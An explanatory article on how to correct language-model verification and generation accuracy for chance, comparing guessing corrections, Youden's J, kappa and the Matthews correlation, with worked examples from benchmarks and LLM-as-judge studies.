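# Chance-Corrected Comparison of Verification and Generation Accuracy in Language Models

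## Why is verification accuracy not directly comparable with generation accuracy?

A language model's generation accuracy is how often it produces a correct answer, such as "Paris" in reply to "What is the capital of France?" Its verification accuracy is how often it correctly judges an answer it is given, such as by replying "yes" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" Many studies find that models score higher at verification, and some measure the gap by subtracting one percentage from the other. But a model that only guesses still gets about half of a balanced yes/no test right, and almost nothing right when it has to produce the answers. Chance-correction methods therefore put both scores on a scale where guessing scores zero before comparing them.

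The comparison matters because self-improvement relies on the belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In self-improvement, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes, a model generates many answers, filters them by its own verdicts and trains on those that remain. The same belief supports the hope that people or weaker models can oversee stronger ones. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) listed that belief among five reasons for confidence in OpenAI's work on making AI systems safe.

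Nobody claims that verification is easier than generation for every task. Leike's own counterexample is the signature, which its owner can write more easily than anyone else can authenticate it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) adds that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as computing it, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. These claims are about effort, as is the finding in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) that OpenAI's automated code reviewer catches a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. A verifier that takes little effort can still be unreliable. Finding out whether models verify more *accurately* than they generate requires comparing scores on two tests, and random guessing would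 earn a different score on each.

### The two tasks and their chance levels

Generation accuracy is the share of open questions that the model answers correctly. Verification accuracy is the share of proposed answers that the model correctly labels right or wrong. The raw gap is verification accuracy minus generation accuracy, with no correction. The chance level of a test is the expected score of a respondent who knows nothing about the questions. It is usually close to zero for open questions, since someone who knows nothing about a basketball game will rarely guess its exact final score.

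The chance level for verification depends on the format. In a pairwise choice between one correct and one incorrect answer, random guessing scores 50 percent. When the model picks one answer out of n, guessing scores 1/n. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models (models that score answers, mostly to guide the training of other models), with one correct and three incorrect answers per prompt. They wanted the lower chance level of 25 percent because it leaves more room between a strong model and a random one. A score of 60 percent is therefore 35 points above chance on their test, but only 10 points above chance on the older pairwise tests.

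The yes/no format, in which the model sees one answer at a time and accepts or rejects it, is the most common in studies of factual knowledge and the hardest to interpret. Its chance level depends on the base rate, the share of answers shown to the verifier that are correct. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives an example in which only one answer in ten is wrong. A verifier that accepts every answer then scores 90 percent, so only a higher score shows any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some studies instead ask for a rating from 1 to 10, which has no such chance level until someone sets a threshold for accepting an answer.

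Verification can be measured with two rates that do not depend on the base rate. The true-accept rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the verifier's accuracy on correct answers, which is the true-accept rate, and its accuracy on incorrect answers, which is 1 minus the false-accept rate. A verifier that accepts everything has a value of 1 for both rates, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent at any base rate.

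Balanced accuracy still depends on the tester's choice of distractors, the incorrect answers shown to the verifier or offered as options. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than "London". *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) measured this effect by replacing the standard distractors in a multiple-choice test with the three other answers whose spelling most resembled the correct one. Accuracy fell from 90.0 to 85.0 percent with the same model and questions. Chance accuracy remained 25 percent, so correcting for guessing would not have removed the five-point drop.

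"Generation-verification gap" has several meanings, some of which involve no comparison of two tests. Song and colleagues use it for the gain from filtering. In their example, a model answers an arithmetic problem five times and gets it right three times, or 60 percent. It then judges its own answers and keeps three, two of them right, which gives 66.7 percent and a gap of 6.7 points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) likewise compares single answers with answers selected from the model's own candidates. "Selection gain" is a clearer name for both. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) instead defines the gap as how often at least one of several samples is correct minus how often the verifier's pick is correct, so a large gap is evidence of a poor verifier.

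### A model that knows or guesses

The problem arose in educational testing long before language models existed. When multiple-choice tests became common, critics thought the scores were too high because comparable fill-in-the-blank tests gave lower ones. According to *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988), the people who devised the first remedy assumed that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the choices.

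Apply that assumption to a language model. Let it know the answers to a share k of the questions and nothing at all about the rest. On open questions it gets k right, because its guesses almost never succeed. On a balanced yes/no test it labels the share k correctly and gets half of the remainder right by luck, so its verification accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2.

The raw gap follows by subtraction:

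(1 + k)/2 − k = (1 − k)/2.

A bias towards yes or no in the model's guesses does not change the average of its true-accept rate and 1 minus its false-accept rate. Suppose the model judges a share k of the answers from knowledge and accepts a share g of the rest by guessing. Its true-accept rate is then k + (1 − k)g and its false-accept rate is (1 − k)g, so g cancels and the average is (1 + k)/2. Memory researchers use the same model of guessing. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) applies it to people who read a story and then judged whether particular clauses had come from it. The paper assumes that a reader who remembers a clause always recognises it and that any other reader says "yes" with some fixed probability, which it estimates from how often readers accepted invented clauses.

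| Share of answers known (k) | Generation accuracy | Verification accuracy | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The model uses the same knowledge for both tasks in every row, yet its verification accuracy is higher than its generation accuracy in every row but the last, and three times as high at k = 0.2. Such a gap is not evidence that the model can recognise anything it cannot produce. Published work has nonetheless drawn conclusions from raw scores. For example, *KG-FPQ* (2024), which tests models with questions built on false premises, reports lower accuracy on a generative task than on a discriminative one and infers that models are worse at generating factual statements than at distinguishing them from false ones. The inference may be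 right, but a difference in raw accuracy cannot establish it.

In the table, each extra point of knowledge adds one point to generation accuracy but only half a point to verification accuracy, so the gap shrinks as the model improves. Verification would therefore be far ahead early in training or in a small model, and the gap would be narrower later in training or in a larger one. Guessing alone produces this pattern, though it could easily be mistaken for a finding about how models learn.

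The size of the spurious gap depends partly on the test design. If the model chooses among n options instead of answering a balanced yes/no question, the gap becomes (1 − k)/n, where k is the fraction of answers it knows. For a model that knows a fifth of the answers, the gap is 40 points with two options, 20 with four and 8 with ten. On a yes/no test where nine in ten proposed answers are correct, the gap rises to 72 points if the model says yes whenever it doesn't know the answer.

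Real results often follow the same pattern. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports multiple-choice accuracy minus free-response accuracy for a range of chatbots. The difference is about 11 points for the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and about 21 for the weakest, GPT-4o mini. Davidson and colleagues publish gaps, which they mark as uncorrected, for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and three of Google's Gemini 3. The largest gap is 39 points, for the smallest GPT 5.4 model, which generated no correct answers and labelled 39 percent of the proposals correctly, less than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. For the other five models, (1 − k)/2 is within two points of the published gap if k is set to the model's generation accuracy. That is a close fit for a formula that uses no verification data, but these are averages over share prices,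 basketball scores and lottery numbers, and an excess in one subject can hide a shortfall in another.

Some gaps between verification and generation accuracy are real. Frary describes a spelling test in which pupils write down words that a teacher dictates. Scores rise when the test is made multiple-choice, partly through lucky guesses and partly because people can recognise spellings that they cannot produce. Frary saw no theoretical basis for predicting how much each contributes, so one has to run the experiment. The recognition effect is clearly large in *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how well models attribute academic papers to their authors. For papers with at most two citations, open recall is close to zero, while recognition is 79 percent even after a correction for chance.

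The know-or-guess model is crude, and Frary calls the view of guessing behind it simplistic. It ignores partial knowledge, such as the ability to rule out one option of four. Studies of human examinees contradict it, since people who go back and answer questions they had left blank are right more often than chance would predict. It is used here as a baseline for the gap to expect when knowledge is the same in both tasks and every guess is blind.

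### The running example: basketball scores

Davidson and colleagues also supply the figures that later sections rescore by each method in turn. They asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of NBA basketball games, using its low reasoning effort setting, which limits how much text it writes before answering. In separate queries, they showed it the true score of a game and a false one, and asked for a verdict on each. They made the false scores by shifting the points by between 1 and 10, so all were plausible near misses. The following results are for games from around 2013.

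| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Generation accuracy | 0.50 (±0.07) |
| True-accept rate | 0.80 (±0.06) |
| Accuracy on false scores | 0.88 (±0.05) |
| False-accept rate | 0.12 (±0.05) |
| Base rate | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 |
| Raw gap | 34 points |

The balanced accuracy is the average of 0.80 and 0.88, and it equals the plain verification accuracy because the base rate is one half. GPT 5.4 leaned slightly towards rejection on these games, rejecting a fifth of the true scores and accepting about an eighth of the false ones. The margins are 95 percent intervals. The raw gap of 34 points has a margin of about 8 points either way if the three errors are independent, which is doubtful because all three figures come from the same games.

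A know-or-guess model that generated half of these scores correctly would verify 75 percent of the proposals correctly, a raw gap of 25 points. GPT 5.4 verified 84 percent correctly, which is 9 points higher. That difference has a margin of about 5 points, on the same assumption of independence, and is larger than blind guessing on the unknown games would probably produce.

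## How do kappa and other linear corrections remove the chance floor?

The know-or-guess model predicts a test score from a share of known answers. Solving it the other way round gives an estimate of that share from the score. Let c be the chance level of a test. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest has an expected score of

p = k + (1 − k)c.

Subtracting c from both sides gives p − c = k(1 − c), and so

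k = (p − c)/(1 − c).

This guessing correction moves chance accuracy to 0, leaves a perfect score at 1 and makes any score below chance negative. On a balanced yes/no test, where c is one half, it simplifies to 2p − 1. A raw score of 60 percent then becomes 20 percent, while the same score on a test with four options becomes 47 percent. If blind guesses at open questions never succeed, generation accuracy needs no correction.

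GPT 5.4 verified 84 percent of the basketball scores correctly, which the correction converts to 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68. Its generation accuracy stays at 0.50, so the gap falls from 34 points to 18. The corrected gap reflects the same evidence as the 9 points by which GPT 5.4 beat the know-or-guess prediction of 75 percent. It is twice as large because each point of knowledge adds only half a point to a balanced yes/no score.

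The correction also makes the gap less precise, because it multiplies each score's margin of error by 1/(1 − c). On a balanced yes/no test this doubles the margin, so the margin on verification grows from about 0.04 to 0.08. Combining it with the margin of 0.07 on generation gives a corrected gap of 0.18 ± 0.10 if the errors are independent. The corrected gap is less than twice its margin, whereas the raw gap was more than four times its margin. The multiplier is smaller for tests with more options, falling to 4/3 with four options.

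Even this margin may be too narrow. Davidson and colleagues describe their margins as 95 percent intervals, and the size of the margins would be right for a pool of about 200 games. But they sampled 50 games per year, and for 50 games margins of that size would be single standard errors. The 95 percent margin on the corrected gap would then be about 21 points, and the gap could be zero.

### Youden's J, kappa and the Matthews correlation

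The guessing correction needs a value for c, which is awkward on an unbalanced yes/no test because the chance level depends on how often a guessing model says yes. Youden's J avoids the problem by using the true-accept rate t and the false-accept rate f:

J = t − f.

In the know-or-guess model, a bias towards yes raises t and f equally, so their difference, J, equals k at any base rate. Balanced accuracy is (t + 1 − f)/2 = (1 + J)/2, so J is balanced accuracy after the guessing correction. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, conclude that J and balanced accuracy contain the same information. For the basketball scores, J is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

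*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a verifier grades two other models, the measured difference between their pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose one model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and another 50 percent. A verifier with the rates above would pass 52.8 percent of the first model's answers and 46.0 percent of the second's, so the true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.8.

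Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters, has the same form as the guessing correction:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that the two raters' label frequencies would produce by chance. When one "rater" is the answer key, pₒ is plain accuracy. If a share b of the answers is correct (the base rate) and the verifier accepts a share s of all answers, then

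pₑ = bs + (1 − b)(1 − s).

With balanced classes, b is one half, so pₑ is one half for every value of s. Kappa is then 2 × accuracy − 1, the same as J.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the true labels and the verdicts, with each coded as 1 or 0. Chicco and colleagues derive its relation to J:

MCC = J × √[b(1 − b) / s(1 − s)].

The Matthews correlation equals J when the verifier accepts answers exactly as often as they are correct. In *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau (2019) prove that kappa is the harmonic mean of two quantities and the Matthews correlation is their geometric mean. Kappa therefore never exceeds the Matthews correlation for a verifier that does better than chance, and the two are equal when there are as many false acceptances as false rejections.

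The next table applies these formulas to a verifier with GPT 5.4's two rates, 0.80 on true scores and 0.88 on false ones, at four base rates. Only the 50 percent row describes the test Davidson and colleagues ran. The other rows assume the two rates would stay the same if the mix of true and false scores changed.

| Base rate | Accuracy | J | Kappa | Matthews correlation | Accuracy minus majority-class score |
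|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.07 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

Kappa halves between the 50 percent row and the 5 percent row, although the verifier treats each kind of answer the same way in both rows. When 95 percent of the answers are wrong, the verifier rejects about 85 percent of all answers. Rejecting 85 percent at random would match the key 81 percent of the time. The verifier matches it 88 percent of the time, which is about a third of the way from the chance level of 81 percent to perfect agreement.

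Verbal labels for kappa make this dependence easy to miss. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors*, a 2022 review, repeats a common scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". On this scale, the basketball verifier's agreement is "substantial" on a balanced test but "fair" on a test with few correct answers.

Kappa is useless when every correct answer has the same label. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports this problem in RewardBench, a benchmark that asks a judge to choose the better of two responses. The standard software always put the better response in position A, so a judge's agreement with the key and its chance agreement both equalled the share of items on which it chose A. Kappa was therefore 0 for every judge. Randomising the positions gave kappas from 0.62 to 0.90 on the same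 benchmark.

### Subtracting the majority-class score

The last column of the table shows the correction that Davidson and colleagues define. They subtract max(α, 1 − α) from accuracy, where α is the share of proposed answers that are incorrect. A verifier that always gives the more common verdict has an accuracy of max(α, 1 − α), so a positive result means that the model is more accurate than that verifier.

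Subtracting the chance floor also lowers the maximum score. A perfect verifier scores only 0.5 on a balanced test, and only 0.1 when one proposal in ten is wrong. Comparing this score with generation accuracy is biased toward generation, whereas the raw gap is biased toward verification. A know-or-guess model scores k on open questions but k/2 on a balanced yes/no test after the subtraction, so its generation looks stronger whenever k is above zero. GPT 5.4's verification score on the basketball games becomes 0.34, which is 16 points below its generation accuracy. Dividing by 1 − max(α, 1 − α), here one half, restores the maximum to 1 and gives 0.68 again.

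Division does not solve the problem on unbalanced tests. At a base rate of 5 percent, the basketball verifier has a negative score because rejecting everything would be right 95 percent of the time, more often than the verifier is. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this score helps someone decide whether to replace blanket rejection with the verifier's verdicts. But the verifier still distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, since it accepts 80 percent of the correct answers and only 12 percent of the incorrect ones.

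One proposed repair for kappa, the version adjusted for prevalence and bias that Delgado and Tibau describe, has the opposite fault. With two labels, it fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals 2 × accuracy − 1 at every base rate. A verifier that rejects every answer would then score 0.90 on a test where 95 percent of the answers are wrong, so this correction does not remove the chance floor.

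### Is kappa the wrong measure when the answers are known?

Collot and colleagues argue that "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known." Kappa was designed to measure how consistently two fallible raters label the same items when neither has the answer key, but someone choosing a judge wants to know how accurate it is against the truth.

Taken literally, the sentence conflicts with their recommendation. They recommend J, which they note is 0 for random guessing, and a score with that property is corrected for chance. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled so that chance is 50 percent instead of 0. Their stronger objection is to kappa's particular correction, which depends on the mix of answers in the test. They point out that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well.

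Users of kappa reply that raw agreement is worse, but J handles the problems of raw agreement as well as kappa does whenever the correct labels are known. *Predicting student outcomes* recommends kappa for unbalanced classes because plain accuracy can mislead there. Norman and colleagues want kappa, or the similar Krippendorff's alpha, to be the main figure reported for any judge, and they cite Collot and colleagues on the failings of raw agreement. Khandelwal (2026) gives an example in *AdversaBench*, where pairs of judges agreed on 80 to 87 percent of verdicts but had kappas slightly below zero, because nearly all the verdicts were "fail".

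Kappa and J can rank two verifiers differently. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. The accuracies and J values below are from their paper, and the other two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | J | Kappa | Matthews correlation |
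|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different models violate the policy. They call A the better judge, which is right for that purpose because A preserves more of the true difference between models. But a moderator who acts on every flag might prefer B, because 41 percent of B's flags are correct, compared with 32 percent of A's. Kappa is higher for B, and the Matthews correlation is nearly the same for both.

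A simulation in the same paper supports balanced accuracy over plain accuracy and the F1 score, but it did not include kappa. In each of 100,000 rounds, Collot and colleagues created three judges with random true-accept and false-accept rates and used each measure to choose one. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked a set of five models in 75.2 percent of rounds, plain accuracy in 67.5 percent, and F1, which ignores correct rejections, in 61.7 percent. Because the rates were random, half of the judges were on average worse than guessing, which is not typical of the judges people choose between in practice.

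Delgado and Tibau reject the defence that kappa's dependence on the base rate is harmless when every verifier takes the same test, because they found cases in which the worse of two classifiers had the higher kappa against the same true labels. However, they judge which classifier is worse largely by the Matthews correlation, which also varies with the base rate. Chicco and colleagues, who favour the Matthews correlation, show that it can be as low as 0.2 when J is 0.9. They distrust J for this reason, because the Matthews correlation is high only if most acceptances and most rejections are correct, as well as most verdicts on each class. Yet they concede that any measure which varies with the base rate describes performance on a particular dataset, and that the base rate of a test set is often arbitrary. *Mind your prevalence!* (2024) offers a balanced version of the Matthews correlation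 for this reason.

J is the better linear correction for comparing verification with generation, because kappa depends on the mix of true and false basketball scores the tester chooses to show. The open-question test involves no such choice. If 5 percent of the scores shown had been true, using kappa would have turned verification's 18-point lead into a 16-point deficit, with no change in what GPT 5.4 knew about basketball. Kappa and the Matthews correlation are more useful when the base rate of the test matches that of the answers the verifier will check in use.

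J still rests on the assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Measures such as d′ and AUROC allow for degrees of evidence. J also combines two rates into one number, so verifiers with the same J can make very different mistakes.

### VerifierBench's normalised balanced accuracy

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, use J under another name. Their benchmark asks an AI agent to write a program that checks solutions to a task, such as cancelling a booking or repairing a piece of software. They then run the program on solutions that the agent has not seen. The main score is

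normalised balanced accuracy = true-accept rate + true-reject rate − 100,

with both rates in percent and averaged over 222 tasks. A program that always accepts or always rejects scores 0. This matters because 3,427 of the 4,993 test solutions are invalid, so rejecting everything would be right 69 percent of the time.

The 19 models that Yin and colleagues tested in a common setup scored between 10.6 and 62.1. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, accepting 67.4 percent of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6 percent of invalid ones. Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, 53.4 and 52.9, but Kimi K3 accepted 70 percent of valid solutions, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 57 percent and rejected more of the invalid ones.

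The averages also don't show how uneven the programs are. In records for nine of the models, at least 88 percent of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Such a program scores 0 on its task, so an average of 50 can come from a mixture of good checkers and useless ones, and does not mean that the typical program can tell valid from invalid solutions half of the time.

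A model that knows nothing about the task can score below 0. Yin and colleagues give no credit when a program crashes, runs out of time or returns no usable verdict. A program that crashed on every solution would get 0% of each class right and score −100. Negative scores on this benchmark can therefore reflect broken code as well as mistaken judgement, and the guessing interpretation of J applies only to programs that return verdicts.

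### How much of the drop from agreement to kappa is due to chance?

Norman and colleagues published the largest set of kappas for language-model judges, based on about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. On one of these, MT-Bench, judges compare two chatbot replies, and the researchers check their verdicts against human preferences. Raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The researchers call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate by that amount.

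Their numbers do not fit their explanation. They attribute the drop to a balanced set of three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie) with a chance agreement of about one third. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives

pₑ = (0.849 − 0.511)/(1 − 0.511) = 0.69.

Balanced three-way labels cannot produce this value. If the human labels are split equally, chance agreement is one third regardless of how the judge distributes its verdicts. With that baseline, an agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, a drop of less than 8 points.

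The two figures probably describe different sets of items. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that the human rated a tie from their definition of agreement, but their labels for MT-Bench include ties. If kappa covers all the items and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67 percent agreement with ties included. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the original study of the benchmark, reports almost the same pair of figures. GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85 percent of the time without ties and 66 percent with them.

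On this reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34-point drop has two parts of similar size. Including the ties lowers agreement from 85 to 67 percent, and correcting for chance lowers it from 67 to 51. Across all 21 judges, the chance correction would account for 16 to 21 points. It lowers the figures of Zheng and colleagues by similar amounts, from 66 percent to 0.49 with a chance level of one third, and from 85 percent to 0.70 with a chance level of one half.

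The results for RewardBench, which has two options and no ties, fit the formula much more closely. On a balanced two-way test, the drop from agreement to kappa should equal the judge's error rate. Claude Sonnet 4 had an error rate of 5.6 percent, and its kappa was 5.8 points below its agreement.

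## Is the chance level of an open-ended answer zero?

The corrected gap of 18 points on the basketball scores uses GPT 5.4's uncorrected generation accuracy of 0.50, on the assumption that nobody guesses a final score by luck. If a respondent who knew nothing about the games could get a tenth of the scores right, the guessing correction would lower generation accuracy to (0.50 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.44 and widen the gap to 24 points. Treating the chance level for generation as zero when it is higher therefore understates verification's lead. The chance level depends on the questions, the number of attempts and the grader, so whether it is near zero needs to be measured for each test.

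The simplest estimate of the chance level assumes uniform guessing. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random pick is right one time in 1,000. But answers are rarely spread so evenly. If 2 is the most common answer and is correct for 3 percent of questions, someone who always writes "2" scores 3 percent without reading a question, which is 30 times the uniform rate. This is an informed guess, which uses knowledge of which answers are common but not of the particular question. Its chance level is the share of questions that have the most common answer.

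Informed guessing would barely raise accuracy on the basketball scores. Suppose that the two teams' points vary independently around the league average, with a standard deviation of roughly 12. The most likely exact score then occurs about once in 2π × 12² ≈ 900 games, so always guessing it would be correct about 0.1 percent of the time. Correcting for this leaves generation accuracy at 0.50.

Other open-ended tests have much smaller sets of plausible answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found several tasks in CORE-Bench that a model can pass by guessing. CORE-Bench asks AI agents to rerun the code behind published papers and report a result. Some of its questions ask for the colour of a line or the label of an axis. When asked for a p-value, some models correctly answered "<0.05" without finishing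 the analysis.

### A baseline that never reads the question

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured how often informed guessing finds the correct answer when many attempts are allowed. They were responding to results such as those of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. The model finds the correct answer to 0.27 percent of the problems with one attempt each, and to 57 percent with 10,000 attempts each. One interpretation is that small models have hidden abilities that a good verifier could bring out.

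Yona and colleagues' baseline lists the most common answers in a benchmark's training set and gives the same list for every problem. Its score with k attempts is the share of test problems whose answer is among the k most common. They compared it with language models sampled up to 1,000 times per question on 128 MATH problems and 128 factual questions from EntityQuestions. For the factual questions, they made a separate list for each type of question.

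They then applied the guessing correction, with the baseline's score as the chance level. On MATH, every Pythia model scored below zero, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters. Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model, found the correct answer to 97 percent of the problems in 1,000 attempts, compared with 73 percent for the baseline, so its corrected score was (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73) = 0.89. On EntityQuestions, the baseline scored higher than even Gemini 1.5 Pro given enough attempts, because some types of question were hard for the models but had few possible answers.

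The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the baseline never repeats a guess, while a model's 1,000 samples contain many duplicates. A model could score below the baseline partly for that reason. But the models' written reasoning supports the guessing explanation. Yona and colleagues read ten of Pythia-12B's solutions that ended in the correct answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine of them.

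They also took ten answers from Llama-3-70B and filled the other 990 attempts from the list of common answers. This scored 91 percent, closing 18 points of the 24-point gap between the baseline and the model. Yona and colleagues suggest that models either know an answer or can do little better than informed guessing, much as in the know-or-guess model. The remaining six points came from later samples, so the split between knowing and guessing is not clean.

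The 73 percent floor is for 1,000 attempts, so subtracting it from a score based on one answer per question would be a mistake. The floor for a single answer is the share of problems that have the most common answer, which is far lower.

### Repeated sampling

If one guess succeeds with probability g, the probability that at least one of k independent guesses succeeds is

1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A guess that succeeds one time in 30 therefore succeeds at least once in 32 attempts with probability 1 − (29/30)³² = 0.66. This assumes that the attempts are independent. A guesser that works through 30 equally likely answers without repeating any is certain to succeed by the thirtieth attempt,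 while one that always gives the same answer gains nothing from further attempts.

The formula also has to be applied to each problem separately. If each attempt by Pythia-160M had a 0.27 percent chance of success on every MATH problem, 10,000 attempts per problem would solve practically all of them. It solved only 57 percent because some correct answers are much easier to produce than others.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck, and recommends values from 2 to 32. Whether 32 is low enough depends on the questions. If the answers are whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 999, at least one of 32 random guesses is correct about 3 percent of the time, but for a question with 30 likely answers, the chance is 66 percent.

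Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the attempts are correct. If that share is one half, a model that guesses right one time in 30 would almost never pass. They apply this measure to a dispute about reinforcement learning. This training improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the original model often does better when both get a very large number of attempts. Some researchers concluded that the original model can solve a wider range of problems. Dragoi and colleagues reply that on tasks with numerical answers, its advantage may come from the number of attempts.

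*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* defines the generation-verification gap relative to pass@k, so repeated guessing inflates it too. If a generator's guesses are right one time in 30 and a verifier picks among 32 of them at random, pass@32 is 66 percent and the verifier's pick is right 3 percent of the time. The resulting 63-point gap comes entirely from chance, but the definition counts the lucky guesses as solutions that a better verifier would have found.

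### Lenient graders

A grader that passes wrong answers raises the floor as well. Let a be the true generation accuracy and f the share of wrong answers that the grader passes. If the grader never fails a correct answer, then

observed accuracy = a + (1 − a)f.

This is the know-or-guess formula with f in place of the chance level c, so a model that gets every answer wrong has an observed accuracy of f. If a grader had marked 5 percent of GPT 5.4's wrong basketball scores as correct, an observed accuracy of 0.50 would mean a true accuracy of 0.47, and the corrected gap would be 21 points. Software can check an exact score by comparing the numbers, so f should be close to zero there. Keeping f low is harder when another language model judges whether a paragraph means the same as the reference answer.

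Graders also fail correct answers, which lowers the maximum score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that passes 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The observed accuracy is then 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.6a. A model with no correct answers scores 30 percent, a perfect one scores 90 percent, and the observed score equals the true one only at 75 percent. Solving for a gives

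a = (observed accuracy − f)/(t − f),

where t is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. The denominator is the judge's own Youden's J, here 0.6.

This correction needs error rates that apply to the model under test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example of a judge that passes 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. The old version of a system answers 63 percent of questions correctly, and the new version answers 65 percent correctly. If the judge passes only 87 percent of the new version's correct answers, the new version appears a quarter of a point worse than the old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers publish the judge's two rates and its J with confidence intervals, and justify any use of one set of rates for several models.

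Lenient grading matters even more with repeated sampling, because each wrong answer is another one the grader might accept. The next table gives the score of a model that only guesses, assuming that guesses and grading errors are independent across attempts.

| Source of lucky passes | One attempt | At least one pass in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess among 1,000 numbers | 0.1% | 3% |
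| Informed guess, right 1 time in 30 | 3% | 66% |
| Grader passes 5% of wrong answers | 5% | 81% |
| Informed guess and lenient grader together | 8% | 93% |

Grading errors are probably less independent than this. A judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, which would make the figures for 32 attempts too high.

### FactoryBench's uncorrected free-form answers

*FactoryBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 69,691 questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots. Its structured formats are multiple-choice questions, sets of true/false statements, rankings and numerical predictions. The paper applies the guessing correction to each, with chance levels from one quarter to one half. In the free-form questions, a model must diagnose a fault or a wrong setting and propose a remedy. Three language models grade each of these answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the median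 of the three grades.

The researchers leave the free-form scores uncorrected because the possible answers are unlimited, so they have no uniform distribution from which to calculate a chance level. They warn that the free-form and structured scores are "not directly comparable in magnitude". For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.7 percent on structured questions about hypothetical events and 15.9 percent on the free-form questions, but the 30-point difference does not measure how much worse the model is at open-ended diagnosis.

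An informed guess has a chance level even though a uniform one does not. In the 3,000-question subset used to test the models, half of the free-form questions are about faults, divided almost equally among 24 causes, and half are about wrong settings, divided among seven variants. A respondent who knew these lists and always gave the same answer to each kind of question, with a plausible remedy, could earn full marks on about 4 percent of the fault questions and 14 percent of the settings questions, or about 9 percent overall. The six models scored between 5.6 and 21.5 percent, so some of them may have done no better than this respondent. The comparison is harsh because the models did not have the lists, but it suggests that a chance level of zero is too low.

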